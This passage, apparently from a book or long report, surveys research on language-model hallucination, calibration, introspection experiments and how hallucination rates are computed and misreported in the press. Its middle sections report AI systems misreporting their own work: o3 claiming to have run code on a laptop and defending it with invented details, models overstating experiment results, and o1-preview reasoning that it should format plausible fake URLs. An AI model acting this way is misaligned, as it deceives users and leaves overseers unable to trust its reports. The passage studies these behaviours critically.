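A model can also state something false that it would reject if asked about it separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 said no and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). In a separate conversation, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

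Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connections between flights. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before working through the question. When that first word was wrong, they then made up a factor, a senator's education or a flight to support it. When asked about these made-up claims separately, ChatGPT labelled 67% of them as false and GPT-4 labelled 87%. All of these claims were false, so a general tendency to say "no" could have inflated both figures.

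The researchers called this snowballing. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the error rate to zero for the senators, at most 10% for the primes and at most 30% for the flights, though a mistake early in the reasoning could still lead to others. Current reasoning models work through a problem before answering, so these errors are now mostly of historical interest. The separate check remains useful because a model reviewing a claim in a new conversation has no earlier answer to stay consistent with.

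### The signal in newer models

The internal signal has held up well in more recent work. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (November 2026), Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues studied five open models with 8 to 120 billion weights. They wrote questions in Arabic and English about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, most of them obscure, and had each model answer every question eight times. They called a fact known if at least 75% of the answers were right, and unknown if fewer than 25% were. Depending on the model and language, between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown.

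For three of the models, the researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts whether the model knows the answer from its hidden state at the end of the question, without the model having to write anything. The probes separated known facts from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.95 for Llama 3.1, 0.92 for the smaller Gemma 4 model and 0.89 for the larger one. Predictions based only on the topic's popularity scored at most 0.60, so the probes weren't simply detecting obscure subjects.

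Those scores are somewhat inflated, because the test left out borderline cases and counted a fact as unknown only if all eight answers were wrong. The doubt about P(IK) also applies here. The models largely failed on the same facts, so a probe could score well by recognising questions that almost any model would get wrong. This hardly matters for a system that has to decide whether to answer, but it makes the probe weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

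More reasoning rarely supplied a missing fact. When the smaller Gemma 4 model reasoned before answering, the share of facts it knew in Arabic rose from 6.5% to 9.0%. That model and the largest one, gpt-oss-120B, wrote about twice as much reasoning for unknown facts as for known ones. In every model, at least 98.8% of the reasoning on unknown facts ended without a right answer. This is partly due to how "unknown" was defined, but the definition allowed for many more right answers. A chatbot that could read the signal that a fact is unknown would do better to search the web or abstain than to keep reasoning.

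### What models say about their confidence

Stated confidence is less reliable than the internal signal, though some current models state their confidence fairly accurately. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at about 98 out of 100 for nearly all of its answers, of which about 82% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale, and was close to calibrated in the ordinary test and mildly overconfident when the evidence it needed was buried.

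*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the larger model in each generation was always better calibrated than the smaller one, but newer models weren't always better than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Brier score of 0.10 (lower is better), while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model released around the same time, scored 0.37. A model that put its confidence at 50% every time would score 0.25. Strong models were underconfident on questions the test classed as unknowable. They gave the minimum confidence of 25% but guessed right far more often than that.

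Models do much worse when they predict their success at research. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a leading model how likely it was to resolve each of a set of mathematical conjectures, and then had it try 87 of them. Its average prediction was 62%, but it resolved only 10%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.35, while a forecaster who said 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. The model did tend to give higher probabilities to the problems it resolved, so its predictions would have been useful for choosing which problem to try first, but not for deciding whether a problem was worth trying.

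There is some evidence about why a model's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion weights claim near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. It also describes a finding by Miao and Ungar that a model's hidden states contain one direction that tracks whether it is right and another, at right angles to the first, that tracks the confidence it will state. A change along one therefore needn't affect the other. If that holds generally, a model's stated confidence mostly measures something other than its chance of being right.

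P(True), which uses the model's probability rather than what the model says, still does fairly well. In *Not One Belief* (2026), it continued to rank right answers above wrong ones throughout a conversation. The probability changed mainly when someone contradicted the answer. It barely changed when someone repeated the question or agreed with the answer, which is reasonable because neither gives the model new evidence.

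### From signal to behaviour

The Arabic and English questions provide the clearest evidence that a model can have the signal without acting on it. When Llama 3.1 didn't know a fact, it said so or hedged 51.5% of the time in Arabic, but only 5.0% of the time in English. Aijaz and colleagues had trained and tested Llama's probe, the most accurate of the three, on equal numbers of Arabic and English questions. All five models hedged more often in Arabic, by varying amounts. Post-training probably taught Llama different habits in each language, since it is hard to see why it would have ten times as much insight into its ignorance in one as in the other.

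*Certainty robustness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated confidence was moderately informative, but that the model was extremely likely to back down when a user told it it was wrong. Someone who tests a chatbot by objecting to its answer may therefore learn more about how readily it backs down than about whether the answer was right.

Developers can try to train a model to act on internal signs of whether it knows an answer. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes one method. A model answers a set of training questions, and the researchers keep its right answers and replace the wrong ones with "I don't know". They measure the model's confidence in each case with a probe, use those measurements to select examples, and train the model on them. The aim is for the model to decline when its hidden state indicates that it lacks the answer, not merely when a question resembles one it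 has seen declined.

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, which suggests that it did not strongly favour any of them, so some sign of its ignorance was probably available. The words "if you know" may have failed because the model recognised Kalai's name and this suppressed a refusal, or because it had never learned to use that sign when responding to those words. The date-only format may also have discouraged a refusal. DeepSeek has published the model's weights, so researchers with enough computing power could train a probe on other people's birthdays and see what it predicts for Kalai's.

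## What chatbots get wrong about themselves

DeepSeek-V3 got its own name wrong, as well as Adam Kalai's birthday. When TechCrunch tested the model in December 2024, it identified itself as ChatGPT, another company's product. The web contains many conversations in which an assistant says it is ChatGPT, so training probably made "ChatGPT" a likely continuation of "I am".

A chatbot often has no better access than an outsider to facts about itself, such as its name or what it did earlier that day, whereas people are usually the best authority on such facts about themselves. What it would need to answer correctly depends on the question. In the table, the system prompt is the instructions a company places before a conversation, and activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

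| Question | What a true answer needs | What the model has |
|---|---|---|
| Which model are you? | The name the company chose | Training text and the system prompt |
| What can you do? | A list of its tools and its results on similar tasks | Often a list of tools, but seldom any results |
| What did you just do? | A record of its actions | The conversation so far, except for anything the software has removed |
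| Why did you answer that way? | Its activations while it was answering | Some influence of those activations on later tokens, but perhaps no ability to describe them |

A model can learn its version name only from text. If a company renamed a model, the weights would stay the same and the old name would become wrong. Most pretraining text predates the model, so the models it describes are older ones. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" as an example of a statement that can be true without any self-examination, because the model probably got it from fine-tuning or from its prompt.

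### Abilities

A system prompt can tell a model whether it has a calculator, but not how good it is at algebra. Companies measure that after training, so the results are not in the training text, and the model has to estimate its own ability. The estimate can be far too high, as Khaitan and colleagues found with mathematical conjectures.

When a model correctly estimates its own ability, that doesn't show that it examined itself. It may say it is bad at three-digit multiplication only because its training included many corrections of its answers. Binder and colleagues point out that another model could reach the same conclusion from the same corrections.

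### Actions that never happened

In April 2025 the non-profit laboratory Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. Its researchers, and an AI agent they had instructed to look for false claims, talked with the model and checked what it said it had done. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some. In one conversation it said it had run a program on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the result into its answer. When users questioned such claims, it often defended them with more invented details.

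The conversation contained no sign of any program running, so the model could see evidence against the claim. But other evidence was missing because, as Transluce noted, the software discards a reasoning model's hidden reasoning between turns. If a user then asks how the model got its last answer, the model may no longer be able to read the reasoning behind it, and has to admit this or make something up.

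In a more recent case, models overstated the results of experiments they had run themselves, so missing records are a poor explanation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to try to invent a training technique as good as a human one they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated these results. Anyone checking a write-up should therefore compare it with the experimental record instead of asking the model whether it is accurate.

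### When a false account is deception

A model's false account of its own actions is deception if the model has the information that the account is false and gives it anyway to make the user believe it. The answer alone rarely shows this. Halstead and Westover note that when an ordinary model falsely claims to have finished a task, the cause could be hallucination, a tendency to please the user, or deliberate deception. Reasoning models provide more evidence because they write out their reasoning. Halstead and Westover told o3-mini to carry out an algorithm exactly as written and report the result, which it was not able to do. Its written reasoning on such requests frequently revealed an intention to deceive.

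Futurism's *Scheming AI* describes a similar case, in which OpenAI's o1-preview was preparing a list of references. Its reasoning included the line "the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones." This differs from inventing a dissertation title because the model's reasoning included the fact that it couldn't look up the links, which a user would take for real ones. It is less clear whether the model aimed to mislead anyone or only to produce something in the requested format.

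To test whether o3 was being deceptive about its imaginary laptop, one could ask it in a separate conversation whether it can run code. A "no" would show that it had the information somewhere, but wouldn't prove deception, since GPT-4 also rejected, in a new conversation, false claims it had just made to defend a wrong answer. Proving deception would require signs in the model's reasoning or activations that the information was active when it made the claim. A chain of reasoning without such signs doesn't rule out deception, because models don't write down everything that affects their answers.

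### Explanations that don't match the computation

In 2025 interpretability researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two main paths running in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

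The model's explanation is the one schoolbooks give for addition, and its training data presumably included many such explanations. The model learned to add through adjustments that made its sums come out right, but it learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the method, and here the explanation is a hallucination even though the sum is correct.

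Written reasoning can be false in the same way. Asked for the cosine of a large number, the same model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and appears to have guessed. In another trial, the user suggested an answer, and the model adjusted its steps to reach that answer. But when a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was taking the root of 64, and the traces showed that it did. An explanation can be accurate, but a reader can't tell from the wording whether it is. The tracing method captures only part of what happens in the network.

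### Predicting its own answers

Binder and colleagues tested whether models have access to information about themselves that outsiders lack. They showed models a prompt and asked questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?", without letting them write out the response first. They then ran the prompt separately to check the prediction. Without special training, models were about as accurate as if they had always guessed the most common result. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

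The researchers then trained a second model on the same examples. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. In the reverse test, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Extra examples didn't close the gap.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises an objection to comparisons of this kind. Two models may differ in training data or in what they learn easily, and one may predict itself better for that reason alone. Another experiment by Binder and colleagues partly answers this objection. They trained GPT-4o further to change its behaviour, without giving it any examples of predictions about the new behaviour. Its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

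A model's advantage in predicting its own behavior holds only for a narrow range of tasks. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" (74.5% against 76.5%). The models also failed to predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model internally simulates a short answer and then identifies the feature, which wouldn't work for a whole story. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reported that leading models do have privileged access to how they would behave, but that this access varies across models and tasks.

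### Injected concepts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested self-reports more directly, by changing a model's activations and seeing whether its answers changed. The main experiment at Anthropic worked as follows:

1. Record the model's activations as it is about to answer "Tell me about dust", and subtract the average for other words. The remaining pattern represents dust.
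2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the pattern to the activations in some trials and leave the others alone.
4. Count a success only if the model reports a thought and names it correctly, and does so before it has written the word.

The last condition rules out cases where a model starts writing about dust, reads its own words and infers that the pattern was injected. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. Lindsey also injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. This did not make the model say yes more often, so the injection wasn't simply making it agreeable.

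A hundred trials with no injection and no false alarms are still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Even at that rate, if half of all trials contained an injection, at least 87% of the reports that named a concept would come from real injections (0.20 / 0.23). A denial is much weaker evidence, because the model missed most injections. After an injection of "ocean", it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

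In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers inserted the word "bread" as the model's own reply, where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When the researchers also injected the concept of bread into its activations before that point, the model tended to accept the word as intended. So the model's answer depended on its earlier internal state, not just the text, and changing that state could make the answer false.

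### Replications and rival explanations

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models, Qwen and Llama, with 821 concepts. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The models seem to detect that something is odd and then make up what it is.

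Qwen's reports of an injection were not entirely reliable either. At one setting, it also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still think the detection is real because Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than that at the same setting.

Post-training strongly affects what models report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the base version of Gemma 3 claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The chat version at one setting detected 10.8% of injected thoughts and gave no false alarms. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that open models' output probabilities reflect injections even when their sampled answers report none. A chatbot's claim to notice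 nothing unusual may therefore be mostly a habit from post-training.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models are specifically detecting changes to their activations. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often classified these as injections too. The models still couldn't separate the two cases when they were given a third option, to say that the text had manipulated them. This suggests that they respond to anything irregular. Singh and colleagues add that the original test could also be passed by a program that no one would call self-aware, one that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number crosses a threshold.

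The newest criticism is that the task is easy. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in pretraining, a simple classifier could read the location from the activations with 98.3% accuracy, while the model answered at chance, 11.1%. By the end, the model reached 89.6%. Even a network with random weights carried some trace of the location. Reporting such an accessible signal is weak evidence that a model could report the steps behind an answer.

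### Are self-reports just more hallucination?

A sceptic could draw a stronger conclusion from the failures:

1. Models learn to talk about themselves from text.
2. The people who wrote that text had no access to the model's present state.
3. So a model's statements about itself don't depend on that state, and are true only by luck.

The account of where the words come from is right for version names, but "only by luck" is an overstatement, because a model that repeats its name from an accurate system prompt is as reliable as the prompt. The argument applies much better to the model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, since it described the textbook method but computed the sum another way.

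A model's reports about itself can depend on its internal state even though it learned the words from text, just as people learn the word "headache" from others. Injecting a concept changes only the model's activations, not the prompt, yet its answers change too. The criticism by Singh and colleagues doesn't refute this, because answers that also react to other things can still respond to the injection. It does cast doubt on whether the model represents the state as its own.

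One sentence can combine both kinds of report. If Qwen says it detects an injected thought about apples when the injected concept was something else, the detection depends on its activations, but the model hallucinated the apples. Lindsey warns that the same applies to Claude's descriptions of how an injection feels, which the experiment can't verify. None of these experiments shows that a chatbot can say why it chose a particular birthday or whether it ran a program. A user can check whether it ran a program by looking for the tool call in the log.

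## How hallucination is counted

The same set of answers can give a hallucination rate of 21%, 25% or 57%, depending on which questions are included in the denominator. Kalai and colleagues gave two small OpenAI models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions from their consistency check, without telling the models how errors or abstentions would be scored. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. Its errors were therefore 21% of all the questions, 25% of those it didn't answer correctly, and 57% of those it attempted. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%.

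### Three rates from one test

Suppose a model gives *R* right answers and *W* wrong ones, and abstains *A* times. The table shows three ways to calculate a hallucination rate from those counts.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Formula | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | *W* / (*R* + *W* + *A*) | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Questions attempted | *W* / (*R* + *W*) | 57% | 79% |
| Questions not answered correctly | *W* / (*W* + *A*) | 25% | 97% |

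The share of all questions that a model answers falsely is the best guide to how many false answers someone with a similar list of questions would receive. It does not show whether a low figure comes from answering correctly or from declining to answer, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

The share of attempted questions that a model gets wrong matters most to someone who already has an answer, because it is the chance that the answer is wrong. The two models look fairly similar by this measure, but it leaves out their main difference, which is that GPT-5-mini abstained on about 2,700 questions.

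One way to calculate a hallucination rate is to take the questions a model fails to answer correctly and count the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. This rate doesn't measure how often the model fails. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one wrong has a rate of 100%, while a model that declines 96 questions and answers the other four wrongly has a rate of 4%.

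This last rate can rise when a model makes no new errors. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 30, which gives a rate of 40%. Its developers then teach it the answers to 20 of the questions it declined. It now gets 70 right and the same 20 wrong, and declines 10, so its rate rises to 67%.

Plain accuracy ignores errors. It puts o4-mini 4.6 points ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave more than three and a half times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini once the question said that only right answers would earn credit, so its low accuracy was partly due to declining questions it could have answered correctly.

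### A rate that is easy to misread

The most widely quoted hallucination rates of 2026 come from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, and models answer each one once, without tools such as web search.

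Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions. This is the measure of restraint in the table above. The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

The company defines the rate as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, but press accounts often treat it as a share of all questions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes it as "incorrect answers divided by total answers", then gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Those can't both be shares of all questions, because they add up to 142%. Under the company's definition, Gemini gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions.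 The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* supports this reading, since it put the net score at 13, close to 54 minus 40.

The same article gives Claude Opus 4.5 an accuracy of 43% and a hallucination rate of 58%, so Claude was wrong on about 33% of all questions. The 30-point gap between the two models' hallucination rates therefore shrinks to about 7 points when wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions. Claude abstained more often than Gemini, but about 43% of the answers each model gave were wrong, leaving partial answers aside.

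The misreading can also make a model look worse than it is. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as "hallucinating at 4.2% on factual questions", but also places it among the models that got at least 45% of the questions right. The 4.2% applies only to the questions the model did not get right, which were at most 55% of the total, so it gave wrong answers to no more than about 2.3% of all questions.

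### Short facts

According to *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), OpenAI hired people to write short questions, each with a single answer that doesn't change over time. A second person answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed. It then had a third person answer 1,000 of them, and estimates from the disagreements that about 3% of the questions are flawed. That error rate hardly matters for a model with an accuracy of 16%, but it would make the test a poor way to compare two models that both get more than 95% right.

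Most SimpleQA questions had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate to be included, so the benchmark's error rates are not estimates of how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use.

A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect even if it is hedged. "This is only a guess, but July 20" therefore counts as an error if the date is wrong, though it isn't a hallucination by the working definition. OpenAI ran its own tests without browsing. A model that could search would find many of the answers online, and its score would depend heavily on how well it searched.

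PersonQA, OpenAI's in-house test of facts about people, is the closest of these tests to the birthday case. Its results must depend heavily on how famous the people are. It is also hard to use for tracking the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports a different internal hallucination benchmark instead of PersonQA.

### Long answers and documents

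OpenAI concedes that it is an open question whether a model that does well on short facts also does well in long answers. With long answers, a tester has to decide whether to count false claims or answers that contain at least one. Aigazine, summarising OpenAI's system card for the earlier GPT-5.2, reports that about 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. These figures are compatible, because an answer with seven or eight separate claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, has about a 6% chance of containing at least one error.

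HalluHard tests models in conversations of several turns and requires citations, so that a grader can check whether the source supports the claim. This is closer to how people use a chatbot for research, but it makes errors harder to count, because a model may cite the wrong page for a true claim, and a mistake in the first turn can cause several more in later ones.

Summarisation tests check whether a model's summary is faithful to a document the tester supplies. A model can do well on them by copying sentences from the document. Because the document contains the information the model needs, a good result is weak evidence that the model will decline to guess a fact it doesn't know, such as someone's birthday.

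Artificial Analysis applies a similar check to legal work in its version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. A panel of three judges grades the work on 120 private tasks. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every requirement. This seems right for a legal document, where one invented case can make the rest useless.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

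*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models reliably answer easy questions correctly. In one prompt, models must count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts come in families of four close variants, and models answer them without outside tools.

The top five models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and variants, they succeeded on an average of 85.8% of the families of related prompts. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

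Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Astra failed about one in 13 families, and a slip on one variant is enough to fail a family. Rojas makes another mistake about the denominator by concluding that the best model still gets about one in 13 easy questions wrong.

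The exam is a better measure of reliability than of hallucination. Only right answers earn credit, so a model that says it can't see the mugs clearly will usually fail along with one that miscounts them. Problems of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and these errors are more like miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK than inventing a dissertation. Kelly and colleagues also selected starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the questions, though easy for people, aren't a fair sample of easy questions.

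### Scores in late 2026

The table gives recent results for leading models. "Max" and "medium" are settings for how much effort the model puts into reasoning.

| Model | Test and date | Result | Share of | Search allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | AA-Omniscience v1.1, December 2026 | 79% right, about 12% wrong | All questions | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | AA-Omniscience v1.1, December 2026 | About 57% wrong | Questions not answered correctly | No |
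| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | AA-Omniscience v1.1, December 2026 | 4% wrong | Questions not answered correctly | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | AA-Omniscience, original version, September 2026 | 51% wrong | Questions not answered correctly | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal benchmark, September 2026 | 4.2% | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Humanity's First Exam, November 2026 | 7.6% failed | Families of four prompts | No |

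Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.2 a net score of 67, which is its accuracy of 79% minus the percentage of questions it answered wrongly. It therefore answered about 12% wrongly, which is 57% of the 21% that it didn't get right. Because the published figures are rounded, the true value of that 57% could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

Two tests gave GPT-6 Astra very different hallucination rates at launch, but both showed a drop from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a fall from 92% to 51%, while OpenAI's benchmark shows a fall from 12.2% to 4.2%.

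OpenAI's own figure was also unstable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch page and found that Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% in about a day. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. That is a lot for a figure of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. If there were 500, the two rates would correspond to 21 errors and 10 errors.

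For one test, Anthropic has published abstentions as well as errors, so readers can calculate other error rates. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model was wrong on 12.1% of questions and unsure on 55.2% in a test in 12 languages. The questions came from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. If the model got the rest right, it gave wrong answers to about 27% of the questions it attempted and 18% of those it didn't answer correctly.

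### Knowledge and restraint since 2025

Leading models have improved a great deal since AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025. The Decoder reported then that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and that Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. The best score is now 67, even though the test has become harder. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the earlier version.

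The model with the highest net score gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions in 2025 and about 12% in December 2026. Much of this fall comes from answering more questions correctly. If Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions it can't get right, as Gemini 3 Pro did, it would still be wrong on only about 18% of all questions. By this calculation, about three-quarters of the fall comes from more correct answers and the rest from declining a larger share of the questions the model can't get right. Counting the change in declined questions first makes the split about even.

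Models have improved less steadily at declining to answer when they don't know. In June 2026, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* quoted AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 92% was higher than Gemini 3 Pro's the year before. Astra then cut the rate to 51% while its accuracy rose by 4 points, so a developer can improve both at once.

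The blog post argues from these rates that bigger models are not the way forward. Five models are too few to establish that, especially when two of their sizes are guesses. The measure also makes small models look better than they are, because they can get a very low rate by declining to answer nearly everything. In December, LFM3-1.7B, a model with under 2 billion weights, had one of the three lowest rates on the leaderboard, at 8%.

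Claude Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives far more wrong answers instead of declining to answer. Out of 1,000 questions, Fable gets about 790 right and 120 wrong. Carbon gets at most about 23 wrong. It also gets at most about 660 right, because any more would put its net score among the top three, which all belong to versions of Fable 5.2. Fable is the better choice if each wrong answer cancels one right answer, but Carbon is better if each wrong answer cancels four, even if it gets only 450 right.

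## Why learning from text produces false facts

All of these models began as base models, which are trained to predict text. This training leads to false statements even if every sentence in the text is true. Kalai and Vempala proved a first version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and Kalai and colleagues extended it in a 2025 preprint and a 2026 article in *Nature*.

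Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People write posts like this, so a good predictor of text has to assign them some probability. These probabilities are useful in a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a program uses them to write its own posts, nearly all the lunches it describes will be made up.

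In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. A base model learns to produce each kind of text about as often as it occurs.
2. Some true statements of each kind are missing from the training data, so the model has to leave some probability for statements it hasn't seen.
3. If the facts follow no pattern, the model can't tell the true unseen statements from the false ones.
4. The false ones are far more numerous, so they get most of that probability.

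### From writing to judging

Kalai and colleagues formalize this by comparing writing a text with judging whether a text is valid. As before, *V* is the set of valid plausible texts, *E* is the set of errors, and err is the probability that a model writes an error. Training texts come from a distribution *p* that contains no errors, and the model's distribution is *p̂*.

In the judging task, called "Is-It-Valid", a classifier has to say whether a text is valid or an error. A coin toss decides where the text comes from. On heads, it comes from *p* and is always valid. On tails, it is one of the errors, picked at random.

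Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a text if it would write that text with a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. The share of texts it misjudges is err<sub>iiv</sub>. The theorem relates the two error rates:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The second term is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The third measures how far the model departs from the training distribution. If *T* is the set of texts the model accepts, then

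$$\delta = |\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|$$

which is the gap between how often the model writes such texts and how often they really occur.

Suppose the only texts are statements of the birthdays of 100 people, who all come up equally often. Each person has 365 possible birthdays, so there are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. The training data give the birthdays of 80 people. A model memorises those and gives each a probability of 1%. It divides the remaining 20% evenly among the 7,300 possible statements about the other 20 people, so each gets a probability of 1 in 36,500.

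The threshold is 1 in 36,400, so the model accepts the 80 memorised statements and rejects everything else, including 20 true statements. Half of the texts in the judging task are true, and the model rejects a fifth of the true ones, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 10%. It writes the memorised statements 80% of the time, which is how often they occur, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because the other 20% of the model's statements use a random date, which is right once in 365 tries.

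### Why the bound holds

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and the proof deals with them separately.

The model may accept an error. Each error appears in the judging task with probability 1/(2|*E*|), but the model accepts an error only if its probability of writing that error is above 1/|*E*|, which is at least twice as high. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err<sub>iiv</sub>.

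It may also reject a valid text. If a share *q* of real text falls below the threshold, these rejections add *q*/2 to err<sub>iiv</sub>, because half of the texts in the task are real. Doubling the error makes this *q*. The model writes below-threshold texts with a probability of at least *q* − δ. Valid texts account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that probability, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. So at least *q* − δ − |*V*|/|*E*| of what the model writes is false. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

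The theorem has to allow for models that never make an error. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check it against a few of these in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes from a lecture by Kalai at MIT. A perfect predictor, with *p̂* = *p*, makes no errors and also classifies almost perfectly. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors either, but real text rarely contains that phrase, so δ is close to 1 and the bound falls below zero.

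In the example with 100 people, a model could also output only the 80 memorised birthdays. They would then make up 100% of its output instead of 80%, so δ would be 20 points, enough to reduce the bound to zero.

### Why prediction keeps δ small

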